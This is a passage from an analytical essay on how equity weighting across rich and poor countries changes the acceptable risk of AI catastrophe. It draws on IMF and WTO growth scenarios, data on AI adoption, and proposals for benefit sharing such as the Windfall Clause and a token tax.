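They then simulated the effect of better preparedness on whole economies, given each country's mix of industries. Growth rose least in Cambodia. Compared with Cambodia, it rose on average 0.6 percentage points more in advanced economies and 0.4 points more in emerging economies. These figures support the direction of the IMF's result but cannot go into the cutoff formula, because they are differences from Cambodia, and nobody knows how much AI added to growth there.

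The study is fairly weak evidence even of direction. It covers only 2023, and early that year only a third of companies in a McKinsey survey regularly used generative AI. Well-prepared countries also tend to be rich, and their banks and technology firms could have grown quickly that year for other reasons. Gambacorta and colleagues assume that an industry is as exposed to AI in every country as it is in the United States, and they count Hong Kong and Singapore, both rich, as emerging economies. The study also uses the same preparedness index as the IMF paper, so any flaw in the index affects both.

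### What these gains do to the cutoff

In the two-bloc world, suppose AI raises consumption by 6% in the rich bloc and 3% in the poor one, which is close to the IMF's high case. With v = 6 everywhere, the rich bloc's own cutoff is 1% and the poor bloc's is 0.5%. The unweighted global cutoff is 0.86%, and equity weights lower it to 0.72% at η = 0.5, 0.60% at η = 1 and 0.51% at η = 2.

If chip controls restrict access and reduce the poor bloc's gain to 2%, the unweighted cutoff for acceptable risk falls only slightly, to 0.81%, because the poor bloc has so little of the world's income. With equity weighting at η = 1, the cutoff falls by more than a fifth, to 0.47%.

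The result is similar for the IMF's own eight regions. Based on their GDP gains, their shares of world GDP and rough population totals, the global cutoff is about 0.7% without weights and about 0.5% at η = 1. Each region's own cutoff is almost always lower than that of the next richer region, so weighting very likely lowers the global cutoff whatever the value of η.

Whether equity weights raise or lower the cutoff depends more on the value of life in poor countries. When the rich gain twice as much as the poor in percentage terms, equity weights lower the cutoff only if v in the poor bloc is more than half of v in the rich one. Logarithmic utility meets this condition, with a v of 3.7 for the poor, and the cutoff falls from 0.96% to 0.87% at η = 1. But Robinson and colleagues' default income elasticity of 1.5 gives the poor bloc a v of only about 1.9. The poor bloc's own cutoff is then 1.6%,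 higher than the rich bloc's, and equity weights raise the global cutoff from 1.07% to 1.32%. Equity weights switch from lowering the cutoff to raising it at an elasticity of about 1.3, or about 1.5 with restricted access.

So the IMF projections support a lower cutoff under the elasticity near 1 that Viscusi and Masterman recommend, but not under the default elasticity of Robinson and colleagues.

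With v = 6 everywhere, the weights matter only if the risk is between 0.60% and 0.86%. Even the United States' own cutoff is only 0.9% in the IMF's high case, so no set of equity weights could justify a risk of 1%. But an AI that adds 4% to world GDP in a decade is probably not the AI that people fear could kill everyone. A system powerful enough to do that would presumably also produce larger gains, which would require a new calculation.

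### Output and income

The calculations so far assume that people receive whatever their country produces. GDP measures what firms and workers produce inside a country, but some of the profits may belong to people abroad. The IMF model has no foreign ownership, so it excludes this possibility. It also treats AI as a rise in productivity that each region gets without paying the company that built the system.

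A few countries own most of the assets that AI makes valuable. Irwin and colleagues point out that the leading model companies are American or Chinese, and that a handful of rich countries hold most of the advanced chips. Firms elsewhere have to rent computing power from those countries. If a hospital in Nairobi uses an American model on rented American chips, Kenya gains only what is left after paying for both.

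If a third of the poor bloc's 3% gain is profit that belongs to shareholders in the rich bloc, the poor bloc's income rises by only 2%, and its own cutoff falls to 0.33%. The same money adds only 0.4 percentage points to the rich bloc's gain, for a total of 6.4%. The unweighted global cutoff stays at 0.86% because total world income is unchanged, but the equity-weighted cutoff at η = 1 drops from 0.60% to 0.48%.

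Foreign ownership could therefore make the weighted cutoff lower than the GDP figures imply. Taxes do not automatically correct this. A government can tax profits that companies report in its territory, but multinational technology companies often move their patents and software to affiliates in low-tax countries and report the profits there. Even when the American government collects the tax, it spends the money mostly on Americans.

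Other benefits cross borders without appearing in GDP. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are available in most countries, and a free chatbot adds almost nothing to measured output, however useful it is. If a student living on $4,000 a year would pay $80 for the help she gets for free, her gain is worth 2% of her consumption. But the two billion people who still lack internet access cannot benefit in this way.

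Exchange rates also pass on some of the gains. In the IMF model, AI makes American services such as education and health care cheaper to provide, so the dollar loses value in real terms, most of all against the currencies of poorer countries. American exports then cost foreign buyers less, so a low-income country could gain more in purchasing power than in GDP.

Nobody has added up these effects for poor countries, so we don't know whether their incomes would rise by more or less than their output. As AI does more of the work, a larger share of income would go to the owners of chips and models, so profits sent abroad may become more important. GDP figures would then overstate poor countries' gains.

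### How much sharing would make the weights neutral

Governments and companies can also change incidence on purpose. Suppose that AI raises consumption by 14% in the rich bloc and 8% in the poor one. With v = 6, the unweighted cutoff is 2.05%, and at η = 1 it is 1.53%. To remove the difference, someone has to move enough money to make the two percentage gains equal. The required share of the rich bloc's gain is

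share to move = poor bloc's share of world income × (1 − poor bloc's gain / rich bloc's gain).

Here the required share is 29% × (1 − 8/14), or about 12%. After sharing, both blocs gain 12.3%, both have an own cutoff of 2.05%, and equity weights have no effect. The rich bloc gives up only 1.7 percentage points of its gain, while the poor bloc's gain rises by more than half. For gains of 6% in the rich bloc and 3% in the poor bloc, the required share is 14%. Even if AI did nothing for the poor bloc, the share would be 29%.

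If v is lower in the poor bloc, less sharing is needed to make the cutoffs equal. With logarithmic utility and initial gains of 14% in the rich bloc and 8% in the poor bloc, moving 1.4% of the rich bloc's gain to the poor bloc would be enough.

If the rich bloc transferred more than the required share of its gain, the poor bloc's own cutoff would be the higher of the two. If it transferred a quarter, equity weights with η = 1 would raise the global cutoff from 2.05% to 2.58%.

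### The Windfall Clause

One proposal for moving this much money comes from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), which suggests that AI companies legally commit to donating part of any extremely large profits before they know whether they will make them. The rate would rise in brackets, as with income tax, based on the company's profits as a share of world output. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

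In the paper's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It would owe $24 billion in the 1% bracket and $464 billion in the 20% bracket, for a total of $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

The companies might agree because the promise is cheap today. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate its expected cost to a company at about $650 million, assuming a 1% chance of ever making such profits and a 10% annual discount rate. That is only 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They argue that American law allows such a promise for the same reason it allows stock options, which can cost a company billions later but are reasonable when it grants them.

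Equalising gains of 14% and 8% in a world economy of that size would take around $3 trillion a year. One company's payment would cover roughly a sixth of this, even if all of it went to poor countries. O'Keefe and colleagues want the money to benefit humanity broadly and to help people harmed by AI, but they do not require all of it to go to poor countries. The people harmed could include unemployed Americans, and paying them would do little to raise the weighted cutoff.

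Governments could instead tax the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better, but note that a company can sign a contract without waiting for a political majority, and that the money can cross borders more easily than most tax revenue. Their main worry is that companies will avoid the commitment through loopholes or clever accounting, or simply break it.

### Taxing AI where people use it

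Irwin and colleagues propose a *token tax* that poor countries could collect themselves. AI companies commonly charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. The tax would add a percentage to that bill and send the money to the government of the country where the customer is. Argentina could then collect revenue from an American model running in an American data centre, and the company could not escape the tax by moving its computers. The tax would cover only sales by large AI companies to final consumers.

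Collecting it would be hard, because the companies themselves count the tokens. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud providers check the count. If that fails, each type of model would incur a standard charge, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. The researchers acknowledge that the first two methods are unsolved research problems. A firm that runs its own copy of an open model would escape the checks unless governments could track the chips.

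Whether the tax moves income between countries depends on who ends up paying it. Suppose a Kenyan customer pays $100 for an AI service and Kenya introduces a 10% tax. If the American company leaves its price unchanged, the customer pays $110, so the $10 the Kenyan government raises comes from a Kenyan rather than from America, and some customers will stop using the service. If competition forces the company to keep the total at $100, about $9 comes out of its revenue. The tax does much for Kenya's own cutoff only in the second case. Irwin and colleagues list the question of who pays as a priority for research, and their argument that the tax would reduce global inequality depends on the answer.

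The home countries of the AI companies may also object. The United States threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries introduce the tax together, which would make retaliation harder.

### Sharing access instead of money

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish three things rich countries could share: the financial proceeds of AI, the resources needed to build it, such as chips and data, and access to finished systems. They warn that sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread the benefits anyway, or impossible because powerful countries have other goals. They also warn that those countries could use sharing to pressure weaker ones.

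The choice of what to share can change the AI gamble's probability of catastrophe as well as its cutoff. Cash transfers raise incomes in poor countries without giving anyone a dangerous system. Sharing the most capable models could give more people access to them, or make competition between developers less safe. Sharing can also reduce the risk if countries must follow safety rules to receive the benefits. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) define benefit-sharing to include only sharing "under conditions of safety". Their framework combines redistribution of economic gains and transfers of technology and skills with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

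A plan that raised the cutoff from 1.5% to 2% would not be an improvement if it also raised the risk from 1.4% to 2.5%, because the risk would go from below the cutoff to above it.

### Does sharing justify taking more risk?

With gains of 14% and 8%, sharing raises the cutoff at η = 1 from 1.53% to 2.05%, so a gamble with a 1.8% risk of catastrophe passes only with sharing. A company that wanted to build a dangerous system could therefore strengthen its case by promising money to poor countries.

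This is partly reasonable, because the poor bloc would be taking the same risk for a larger reward, and people accept more risk for better pay in ordinary jobs. Equalising the gains also raises the weighted cutoff only to 2.05%, a risk that would already be acceptable without weighting.

But the higher cutoff applies only if the sharing happens. If people expect the company to keep its promise with probability q, the promise raises the cutoff by only a fraction q of the difference between the cutoffs with and without sharing. To justify a risk of 1.8%, q would have to be at least 52%. The timing makes the promise harder to believe. Everyone bears the risk when the company builds the system, but the payments come years later, when the company may be more powerful than the governments that would have to enforce them. A voluntary pledge should therefore add very little to the cutoff. A binding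 contract with independent enforcement could add more, and money already paid into a fund could add even more.

Others reject the idea that sharing is something to trade for permission. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. Their case does not rest on a cost-benefit calculation, although one of their five arguments partly depends on consequences. This argument, from beneficence, is that developers can often do enormous good while giving up little in comparison.

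The other arguments are based on rights and fairness. People have a right to essentials such as food, health care and education, and technology is often the best way to provide them. It is unfair that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. AI developers owe something in return for the knowledge they use, which people all over the world have built up over centuries. The rules of the world economy already work against poor countries, so those who benefit from these rules have a duty to help.

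Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that none of these arguments is decisive alone. The claim from human rights, for example, no longer applies once everyone's basic needs are met, and Robert Nozick denied that people must pay for public goods they merely receive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies actively use public knowledge to make money. They accept that inventors may deserve a larger share than others, but not that inventors may keep everything. They do not say how large everyone else's share should be, or whether it should come through taxes, cheap products or a global fund.

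If they are right, a company that shares its gains is meeting an obligation that it would have at any level of risk, and sharing does not entitle it to take more risk. Their view does not provide a cutoff for acceptable risk, though, and a company could share generously while taking a risk that no country would accept for itself. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also mention, but do not develop, the argument that developers may owe compensation to people they expose to risk. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly say that humanity at large will have borne the risk of the innovations behind any windfall. Developers would owe this compensation to people in poor countries even if AI had already made those people richer, and paying it would not show that the risk had been worth taking.

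## When poor countries catch up: the WTO scenarios and the evidence on diffusion

Equity weights raise the acceptable risk if AI increases incomes by a larger percentage in poor countries than in rich ones. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) *World Trade Report 2025* simulates one future in which this happens and another in which rich countries gain most. The two futures make a good test of the weights because AI adds nearly the same amount to world income in both.

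### The WTO scenarios

The WTO economists used a model of the world economy to compare incomes in 2040 with and without AI. In the model, firms become more productive by giving some of their workers' tasks to AI. AI also lowers the cost of trade, for example by translating documents and helping firms comply with regulations. The average productivity gain is about 0.7 percentage points a year, based on Aghion and Bunel's estimate. That is faster than even the IMF's high case, and the WTO model runs for 15 years instead of ten. World GDP in 2040 is 12 to 13% higher with AI than without it, a gain about three times as large as in the IMF's high case.

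In the *divergence* scenario, the present gaps between countries in digital infrastructure and policy remain. Most of the gains come from "advanced AI", which helps highly skilled workers most. Rich countries gain most because they have more of these workers and better infrastructure.

In the *infrastructure* scenario, lagging countries close half the gap in digital infrastructure and related policies. The technology also differs, with most of the gains now coming from "basic AI", the kind people already use, which benefits medium-skilled workers most.

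The *catch-up* scenario keeps these assumptions and also lets poorer countries learn to use AI better. A bank in Dhaka that checks loan applications with AI, for example, closes part of its productivity gap with banks in the leading region.

| Scenario | High-income countries | Middle-income countries | Low-income countries | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 13.7% | 10.6% | 7.6% | 12.0% |
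| Infrastructure | 12.2% | 12.4% | 11.0% | 12.2% |
| Catch-up | 12.4% | 14.1% | 15.3% | 13.2% |

(For middle-income countries in the catch-up scenario, the WTO's chart gives 14.1% and its text 14.4%.)

A fourth scenario makes poorer countries better at producing AI services themselves, and its results almost match those of the infrastructure scenario. AI services are easy to import, and they make up only about 2% of output in 2040. In the model, Bangladesh gains by using AI well, even if other countries build it.

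Rich countries gain less in the infrastructure scenario than in the divergence scenario, although their own infrastructure is unchanged. Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth*, explain that this is because basic AI does less for highly skilled workers, whom rich countries employ in larger numbers. So the scenarios change the technology while also improving conditions in poor countries. None of them shows how much poor countries would benefit from better infrastructure if advanced AI still produced most of the gains.

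### How catch-up reverses the effect of the weights

In the two-bloc world with v = 6, the WTO's high- and low-income gains, rounded to whole percentages, give these cutoffs:

| Scenario | Rich bloc's gain | Poor bloc's gain | Gain in world income | Unweighted cutoff | Cutoff at η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 14% | 8% | 12.3% | 2.05% | 1.53% |
| Catch-up | 12% | 15% | 12.9% | 2.14% | 2.40% |

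World income and the unweighted cutoff are nearly the same in both rows. The weighted cutoff is more than 50% higher under catch-up, because most people live in the poor bloc and their percentage gain is almost twice as large. Under catch-up, weighting therefore makes some risks acceptable that would otherwise be too high, such as 2.3%, while under divergence it rules out some that would otherwise be acceptable.

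Partial catch-up may not be enough for the weights to raise the cutoff rather than lower it. Between the two rows, the poor bloc's gain matches the rich bloc's, at 12.7%, only two-thirds of the way from divergence to catch-up. Likewise, for someone who expects one of these two futures but does not know which, the weights raise the cutoff only if she thinks catch-up is at least twice as likely as divergence.

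She would need less confidence if v is lower in poor countries. Under divergence, the weights lower the cutoff only if the income elasticity of the value of life is below about 1.24. With Robinson and colleagues' default of 1.5, the weights would raise the cutoff even under divergence. The result for catch-up is more robust because it holds for any elasticity above about 0.9.

### Why middle-income countries matter most

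The two-bloc world has no middle, but most people live in middle-income countries. The WTO economists use the World Bank's income groups for 2024–25, which put China, India, Brazil and Nigeria in the middle. In round figures, at market exchange rates, high-income countries have 17% of the world's people and 64% of its income. Middle-income countries have 74% of the people and 35.5% of the income, and low-income countries 9% and 0.5%. With these shares, the WTO's gains and v = 6, the global cutoffs are:

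| Scenario | Unweighted | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 2.09% | 1.81% | 1.52% |
| Infrastructure | 2.04% | 2.04% | 1.95% |
| Catch-up | 2.17% | 2.32% | 2.45% |

These are new calculations, not WTO results. The weights still lower the cutoff under divergence and raise it under catch-up, though by less than in the two-bloc world. In the infrastructure scenario, the weights barely change the cutoff at η = 1 because the three groups gain similar percentages.

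At η = 1, middle-income countries make up 74% of the average, so whether equity weighting raises or lowers the cutoff for acceptable risk depends mostly on their gain. If they catch up as in the WTO's best scenario while low-income countries' gain stays at 7.6%, the weights still raise the cutoff slightly, from 2.16% to 2.20%. If instead low-income countries catch up and middle-income countries' gain stays at 10.6%, the weights lower it from 1.96% to 1.89%.

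Both results reverse at η = 2, because low-income countries are so poor that their 9% of the world's people then receive about half of the weight in the average. Their weight would be somewhat lower with exchange rates that adjust for lower prices in poor countries. Economists who choose a high η therefore need to know much more about countries such as Niger and Malawi, where the evidence is weakest.

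China and India each have about a sixth of the world's people. China also has about a sixth of the world's income, so moving from no weighting to η = 1 barely changes its share in the average. India has only about 3.5% of the world's income, so its share rises fivefold. A larger gain in China therefore raises both cutoffs by about the same amount, while a larger gain in India mainly raises the weighted one.

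If China's gain in the catch-up scenario is cut to 8%, the unweighted cutoff falls to 2.00% and the weighted one to 2.15%, so the weights still raise the cutoff by 0.15 percentage points. If India's gain is cut to 8% instead, both cutoffs come to about 2.1%, and the effect of the weights disappears. Whether equity weighting favours more risk could therefore depend on whether AI enriches India. The WTO's average for middle-income countries doesn't show whether it will, and the IMF economists projected a smaller gain for emerging Asia than for China.

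### Gains that do not need a dangerous AI

The catch-up scenario has a weakness as an argument for accepting catastrophe risk, because its gains come mostly from basic AI. People already use this kind of AI, and few of them expect it to kill everyone. If poor countries can get these gains without a more dangerous system, the gains should not count in favour of building one.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* concludes that developing countries can benefit from AI without building trillion-dollar models. What it calls "small AI" can give people expert advice through text messages and voice calls on basic phones, even where electricity and internet access are limited.

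In the two-bloc world, the rich bloc gains 12% from AI and the poor bloc gains 15%. If existing AI would eventually provide 4 percentage points of the rich bloc's gain and 10 points of the poor bloc's, the dangerous system adds only 8% for the rich and 5% for the poor. The unweighted cutoff for building it is then 1.19%. Equity weights lower the cutoff to 0.93% because the poor bloc gains less than the rich bloc from the dangerous system, even though it gains more from AI overall.

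The split between existing and future AI is artificial. Developers often use their largest models to train small, cheap ones, so stopping work on the most advanced systems could slow the spread of useful tools in poor countries. Better AI might also work more reliably in languages such as Hausa or Lao. But the calculation should include only the benefit these improvements add beyond what existing AI provides, and the WTO scenarios don't measure that.

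### How far AI use has spread

Data on AI use give some indication of whether catch-up has begun. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) estimates that 24.7% of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North (the richer industrialised countries) used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. Microsoft's figures for the second quarter of 2026 were 28.8% and 16.2%, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI adoption rate over 40%, ranks 12th place globally* (2026).

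Microsoft calls this a widening divide, and the gap did grow from 10.6 to 12.6 percentage points. But the cutoff depends on proportional gains, so the ratio between the two rates is more informative. The South's rate was 57% of the North's at the start and 56% at the end, so poor countries were neither catching up nor falling much further behind. In the divergence scenario, the poor bloc's gain is also 57% of the rich bloc's, but the match is a coincidence.

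Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, finds a much larger gap in the use of its product. Its index divides each country's use by the use expected from its working-age population. In September 2025, Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Anthropic also reported that, across countries, a 1% higher GDP per person went with a 0.7% higher score. By that relationship, people in a country with a tenth of the income per person would use Claude about a fifth as much. India is still among the five countries with the most total use because its population is so large.

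Microsoft's estimate is probably the better guide to AI use in general, since Claude is only one product and especially popular with programmers. Neither company is neutral, and less than a year of data is weak evidence about 2040. Still, the WTO's catch-up scenario requires poorer countries to gain more than rich ones, and so far they use AI less.

The WTO and the International Chamber of Commerce found that two-thirds of the firms they surveyed in high-income countries used AI, compared with fewer than a third in low-income ones. In Nigeria, the World Bank found that formal businesses had adopted AI at levels comparable to those in the United States, according to Nairametrics' *Microsoft warns Africa risks becoming AI consumer, cites weak adoption* (2026). But most Nigerians work outside the formal sector, on small farms or in market stalls, so adoption by registered companies could leave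 most people's incomes unchanged.

### What holds adoption back

Nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing they need to use AI, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. In sub-Saharan Africa, almost a third of rural schools have no reliable electricity and more than two-thirds have no secure internet access, as The Corner's *World Bank sees AI as opportunity for developing countries to accelerate growth* reports. Only about one in five people in low-income countries is online, although phone-based tools could reach some of the rest.

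Higher incomes and better internet access would not remove every obstacle to AI use. Microsoft found lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Chatbots are trained on written text, so they tend to work worse in these languages. The problem can shrink as models improve, and Microsoft partly attributes faster adoption in Asia in early 2026 to better performance in Asian languages.

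Government policy also affects access to AI. Under WTO rules, some low-income countries may charge tariffs of up to 45% on the equipment that AI needs. About 70% of high-income countries have adopted an AI policy, compared with 8% of low-income countries, according to Bacchetta and colleagues. Countries without a policy may also lack the officials to run training programmes or buy suitable software for schools and courts, though having a policy does not guarantee results.

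Closing half of the infrastructure gap by 2040 seems possible, given how quickly mobile phones spread. On the WTO's figures, however, this alone would leave the cutoff about the same with and without equity weights. For the weights to raise the cutoff noticeably, poor countries would also have to become nearly as good as rich ones at using AI in their work, which depends on skills and management as well as infrastructure. The present evidence fits an outcome between the divergence and infrastructure scenarios better than it fits catch-up. In that outcome, if v is the same everywhere, equity weights would lower the acceptable risk, perhaps only slightly.

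### Why use is not income

This judgement relies on data about use, and a country's use of AI can be a poor guide to the income it gains. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) reports that 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI in early 2026, compared with 31.3% in the United States, which ranked 21st. Microsoft counts a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe in the same way as a programmer who works with one all day, so the gap in use doesn't show that AI has raised incomes twice as much in the Emirates.

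If using AI raised every user's income by the same percentage, the Global South's gain, as a percentage of income, would be about 56% of the North's. To equalize the two, the percentage gain per user would have to be about 1.8 times as large in the South as in the North. To match the catch-up scenario, it would have to be about 2.2 times as large.

That could happen if AI replaced experts whom people in poor countries cannot reach. A farmer with no agronomist to ask may gain more from a chatbot than a consultant who uses one to edit slides. The World Bank reports that Indian farmers who received advanced weather forecasts had lower costs, according to Daily Sabah's *AI gives lifeline to developing nations in weak growth era*. The Bank also estimates that AI could considerably raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, close to the 18.7% in high-income ones.

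The World Bank also estimates that 4.5% of jobs in poorer countries are at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in rich countries, and presents the difference as good news for poorer countries. It may be good for their workers, but firms automate jobs to produce the same output at lower cost, so a country with fewer jobs to automate also has less to gain in GDP. In the WTO's model, moving tasks from workers to AI is one of the main sources of growth.

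Anthropic (2026) found that coursework makes up a larger share of AI use in the poorest countries than elsewhere. This learning may eventually raise students' incomes, but the effect will take years to appear. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that people get better results from Claude the longer they have used it. Rich countries' early start could therefore be a bigger advantage than adoption rates suggest, at least until newer users gain the same experience.

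Trials that measure outcomes directly would be better evidence than data on use, but few come from poor countries, and their findings are mixed. The WTO cites studies of customer support and professional writing in which less skilled workers improved most, which supports its assumption that basic AI helps such workers. Many of the support workers were in the Philippines, but the researchers measured how many problems they solved per hour, and an employer can keep the benefit of faster work instead of raising pay.

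Running a business seems to be different. Otis and colleagues (2024), whom the WTO also cites, found in a trial with small-business owners in Kenya that AI advice did more for those already performing well. The stronger performers used advice suited to their own business, while weaker performers tended to follow generic suggestions. If this is typical, AI could raise a poor country's average income while doing little for the people who most need the money.

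The WTO cites evidence that AI can take over routine grading, which leaves teachers more time for individual students. This could plausibly raise incomes, especially where classes are large, but only if students learn more and then earn more as a result.

### Who gains within a poor country

National averages hide differences of this kind, which can be large enough to reverse the result. In the two-bloc world under catch-up, the poor bloc gains 15% on average and equity weights raise the cutoff from 2.14% to 2.40%. In developing countries, it is common for the richest fifth of people to have half of the income. If that is true of the poor bloc, and its richest fifth gain 25% while everyone else there gains 5%, the average gain is still 15% and the unweighted cutoff stays at 2.14%. But the weighted cutoff at η = 1 falls to 1.60%. The weights would raise the cutoff only if the poorer four-fifths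 gained about 12% or more.

The WTO's simulations give reasons both to expect and to doubt such a pattern. Wages for highly skilled workers fall by 3 to 4% relative to those of low-skilled workers, and real wages rise for every group. But the return on capital rises much faster than wages, because AI services need a lot of equipment and replace some labour. In low-income countries, it rises by 9.5 percentage points more than wages under divergence and 12.3 points more under catch-up. The scenario that helps poor countries most therefore also tilts their gains most towards people who own factories, buildings and computers. *Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025), the staff paper behind the simulations, cautions that the size of these shifts depends on how fast AI grows and how easily it replaces other inputs.

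A tax on these returns could pay for schools or cash transfers, but only if the government can collect it and chooses to spend it that way. Because the gains go disproportionately to owners, some of them abroad, a rise in the GDP of India or Nigeria does not by itself show that equity weighting raises the acceptable risk.

### A risk that poor countries did not choose

Even if AI did enrich the world's poorest people, many people would object to using that poverty to justify taking more risk. None of the companies building the most capable systems has asked people in Niger whether they would accept a 2.4% chance of dying for a 15% rise in income. An executive in San Francisco who cites Niger's need for growth as a reason to go ahead is speaking for people who had no part in the decision.

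The cutoff cannot resolve this objection, because it measures welfare and does not establish consent. Even if a surgeon is right that an operation would leave her patient better off on balance, she still needs his permission.

A defender of the gamble could reply that if governments blocked an AI that would have raised incomes in Niger, they would also be imposing a loss on people there without their agreement. Utilitarians may find this reply sufficient. Others think that exposing someone to a new danger requires her permission but failing to make her richer does not, so a risk below the cutoff can still wrong the people who bear it. A risk above a country's own cutoff is harder to defend on any view, because it leaves people there worse off on balance and they never agreed to it.

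People might also refuse a gamble that passes the test so that they can wait for a better one. Waiting is often possible, but the cutoff only compares taking the gamble with never taking it. Suppose that a person in the poor bloc has 40 years left to live, v is 6, and AI would raise her income by 15%. At a risk of 2.4%, going ahead now is worth about a quarter of one year's consumption to her over her lifetime, because the expected loss nearly cancels the gain. If waiting ten years halved the risk, the gamble would be worth about 2.3 years' consumption, even though she would enjoy the higher income for only 30 years. Her need for growth therefore gives her a reason to want safer AI as well as faster AI. This calculation leaves out discounting and any lives that AI could save in the meantime.

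Poor countries also have a large stake in safety. If the catastrophe happened, 80% of the dead would be in the poor bloc, so its governments have a strong claim to take part in decisions about the risk.

Giving each government a vote would still not settle whether its people consent. In the example where the poor bloc's richest fifth gain 25% and everyone else there gains 5%, the richest fifth would accept a risk of up to 4.2%, and the others only 0.8%. A government that listened mainly to its richest citizens could agree to a 2.4% risk that most of its people would be better off refusing.

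## When AI makes poor countries poorer

In the IMF and WTO scenarios, AI enriches every group of countries at least a little. If it made poor countries poorer, their people would be better off without it even if it were perfectly safe. Equity weights can then lower the world's acceptable risk to zero.

### The loss that cancels the rich bloc's gain

Suppose that AI raises consumption in the rich bloc and lowers it in the poor one. The weighted gain is zero when

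poor bloc's loss = rich bloc's gain × (rich bloc's total income / poor bloc's total income) × (poor person's income / rich person's income)^η.

The rich bloc's total income is 2.5 times the poor bloc's, and its income per person is ten times as high. If the rich bloc gains 14%, the poor bloc would have to lose 35% of its consumption to cancel the gain in an unweighted calculation. At η = 1, a 3.5% loss cancels it, although world income still rises by 9%. At η = 2, a 0.35% loss does. If the poor bloc loses more than the break-even amount, no risk of catastrophe is acceptable, because the weighted net gain is negative even without counting that risk.

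These are the global cutoffs when the rich bloc gains 14% and v = 6:

| Change in the poor bloc's consumption | Change in world income | Unweighted | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +10.0% | 1.67% | 1.03% | 0.47% | 0.06% |
| −1% | +9.7% | 1.62% | 0.94% | 0.33% | none |
| −3.5% | +9.0% | 1.50% | 0.70% | 0 | none |
| −12% | +6.6% | 1.10% | none | none | none |

The value of life, v, made the direction uncertain in earlier cases. Here it affects only the expected cost of the catastrophe, not the size of the poor bloc's loss that cancels the rich bloc's gain. Equity weights lower the global cutoff whatever v is in either bloc, because the poor bloc's own cutoff is below zero and the rich bloc's is above it. The fixed weights make the cancelling loss slightly too large. Solving exactly with the matching utility functions gives losses of 3.2% at η = 1 and 0.31% at η =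 2.

In dollars, a rich person on $40,000 gains $5,600 a year, and for each such person there are four people on $4,000. At η = 1, a loss of $140 for each of the four cancels out her gain. At η = 2, a loss of $14 each is enough. Someone who finds it absurd to give up $5,600 to spare four people $14 each has a good reason to reject η = 2. A defender of the weights can answer that the rich person could pay the four people the $56 they lose in total and keep the rest. But *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) points out that no system of global governance exists to make such payments across borders, and that governments care mainly about their own citizens.

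### Robots that replace low-wage workers

The best-known model of how AI could hurt poor countries is from the IMF paper *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020). It divides the world into an advanced region and a developing one. Firms in both use labour, ordinary capital and "robots", which include AI software as well as machines. The regions differ only in general productivity, which makes output per person 15 times higher in the advanced one. The model treats the AI revolution as a doubling of robot productivity in both regions.

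The results depend on σ (sigma), which measures how easily robots replace workers. In the model,

ratio of robots per worker in the two regions = (ratio of wages)^σ.

If wages are ten times higher in the advanced region, firms there use ten times as many robots per worker at σ = 1, but 1,000 times as many at σ = 3, because replacing a worker saves more where wages are higher. At σ = 3, the advanced region therefore starts with far more robots and gains more when they improve. Its GDP eventually rises by about 39%, and the developing region's rises by less. At σ = 1, both regions gain the same percentage.

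Replacing workers therefore widens the income gap between the regions, but it does not by itself make the developing region poorer in absolute terms in the long run.

The realistic value of σ is uncertain. In data on factory robots from 43 countries, Alonso and colleagues found that robots per worker rise about 1.65% for each 1% rise in wages, and they suggest a range of 1.5 to 3 for σ. They do not claim to have estimated it rigorously, since something else, such as good management, could raise both wages and robot use. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Widen the Gap Between Rich and Poor Nations*, Alonso, Kothari and Rehman (2020) stress that their conclusions depend critically on whether robots replace workers.

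### Capital that moves to rich countries

Output in a developing region can fall temporarily when investment moves abroad. Better robots are most profitable where wages are high, so savers in the developing region lend to the advanced one. At σ = 3, the developing region's stock of ordinary capital shrinks for an extended period, and its GDP falls before it recovers. Wages drop in both regions, but further and for longer in the developing one.

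This fall in GDP does not make the developing region's own cutoff negative. Its households earn interest on what they have lent, and in the long run they consume more than their region produces. Alonso and colleagues conclude that the new technology raises welfare in both regions. If the developing region stopped money from leaving, it would avoid most of the early fall in output but lose almost all of its long-run gain in consumption, which would lower the risk it should accept.

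But the model has only one household in each region, which owns everything there. In a real poor country, the people who invest abroad are rarely those whose wages fall. Suppose the richest fifth of the poor bloc have half of its income and gain 14%, like people in the rich bloc, while everyone else there loses 8%. The poor bloc then gains 3% on average, and world income rises by almost 11%. Yet with weights applied to each income group at η = 1, the weighted sum of gains and losses is slightly negative, so no catastrophe risk is acceptable.

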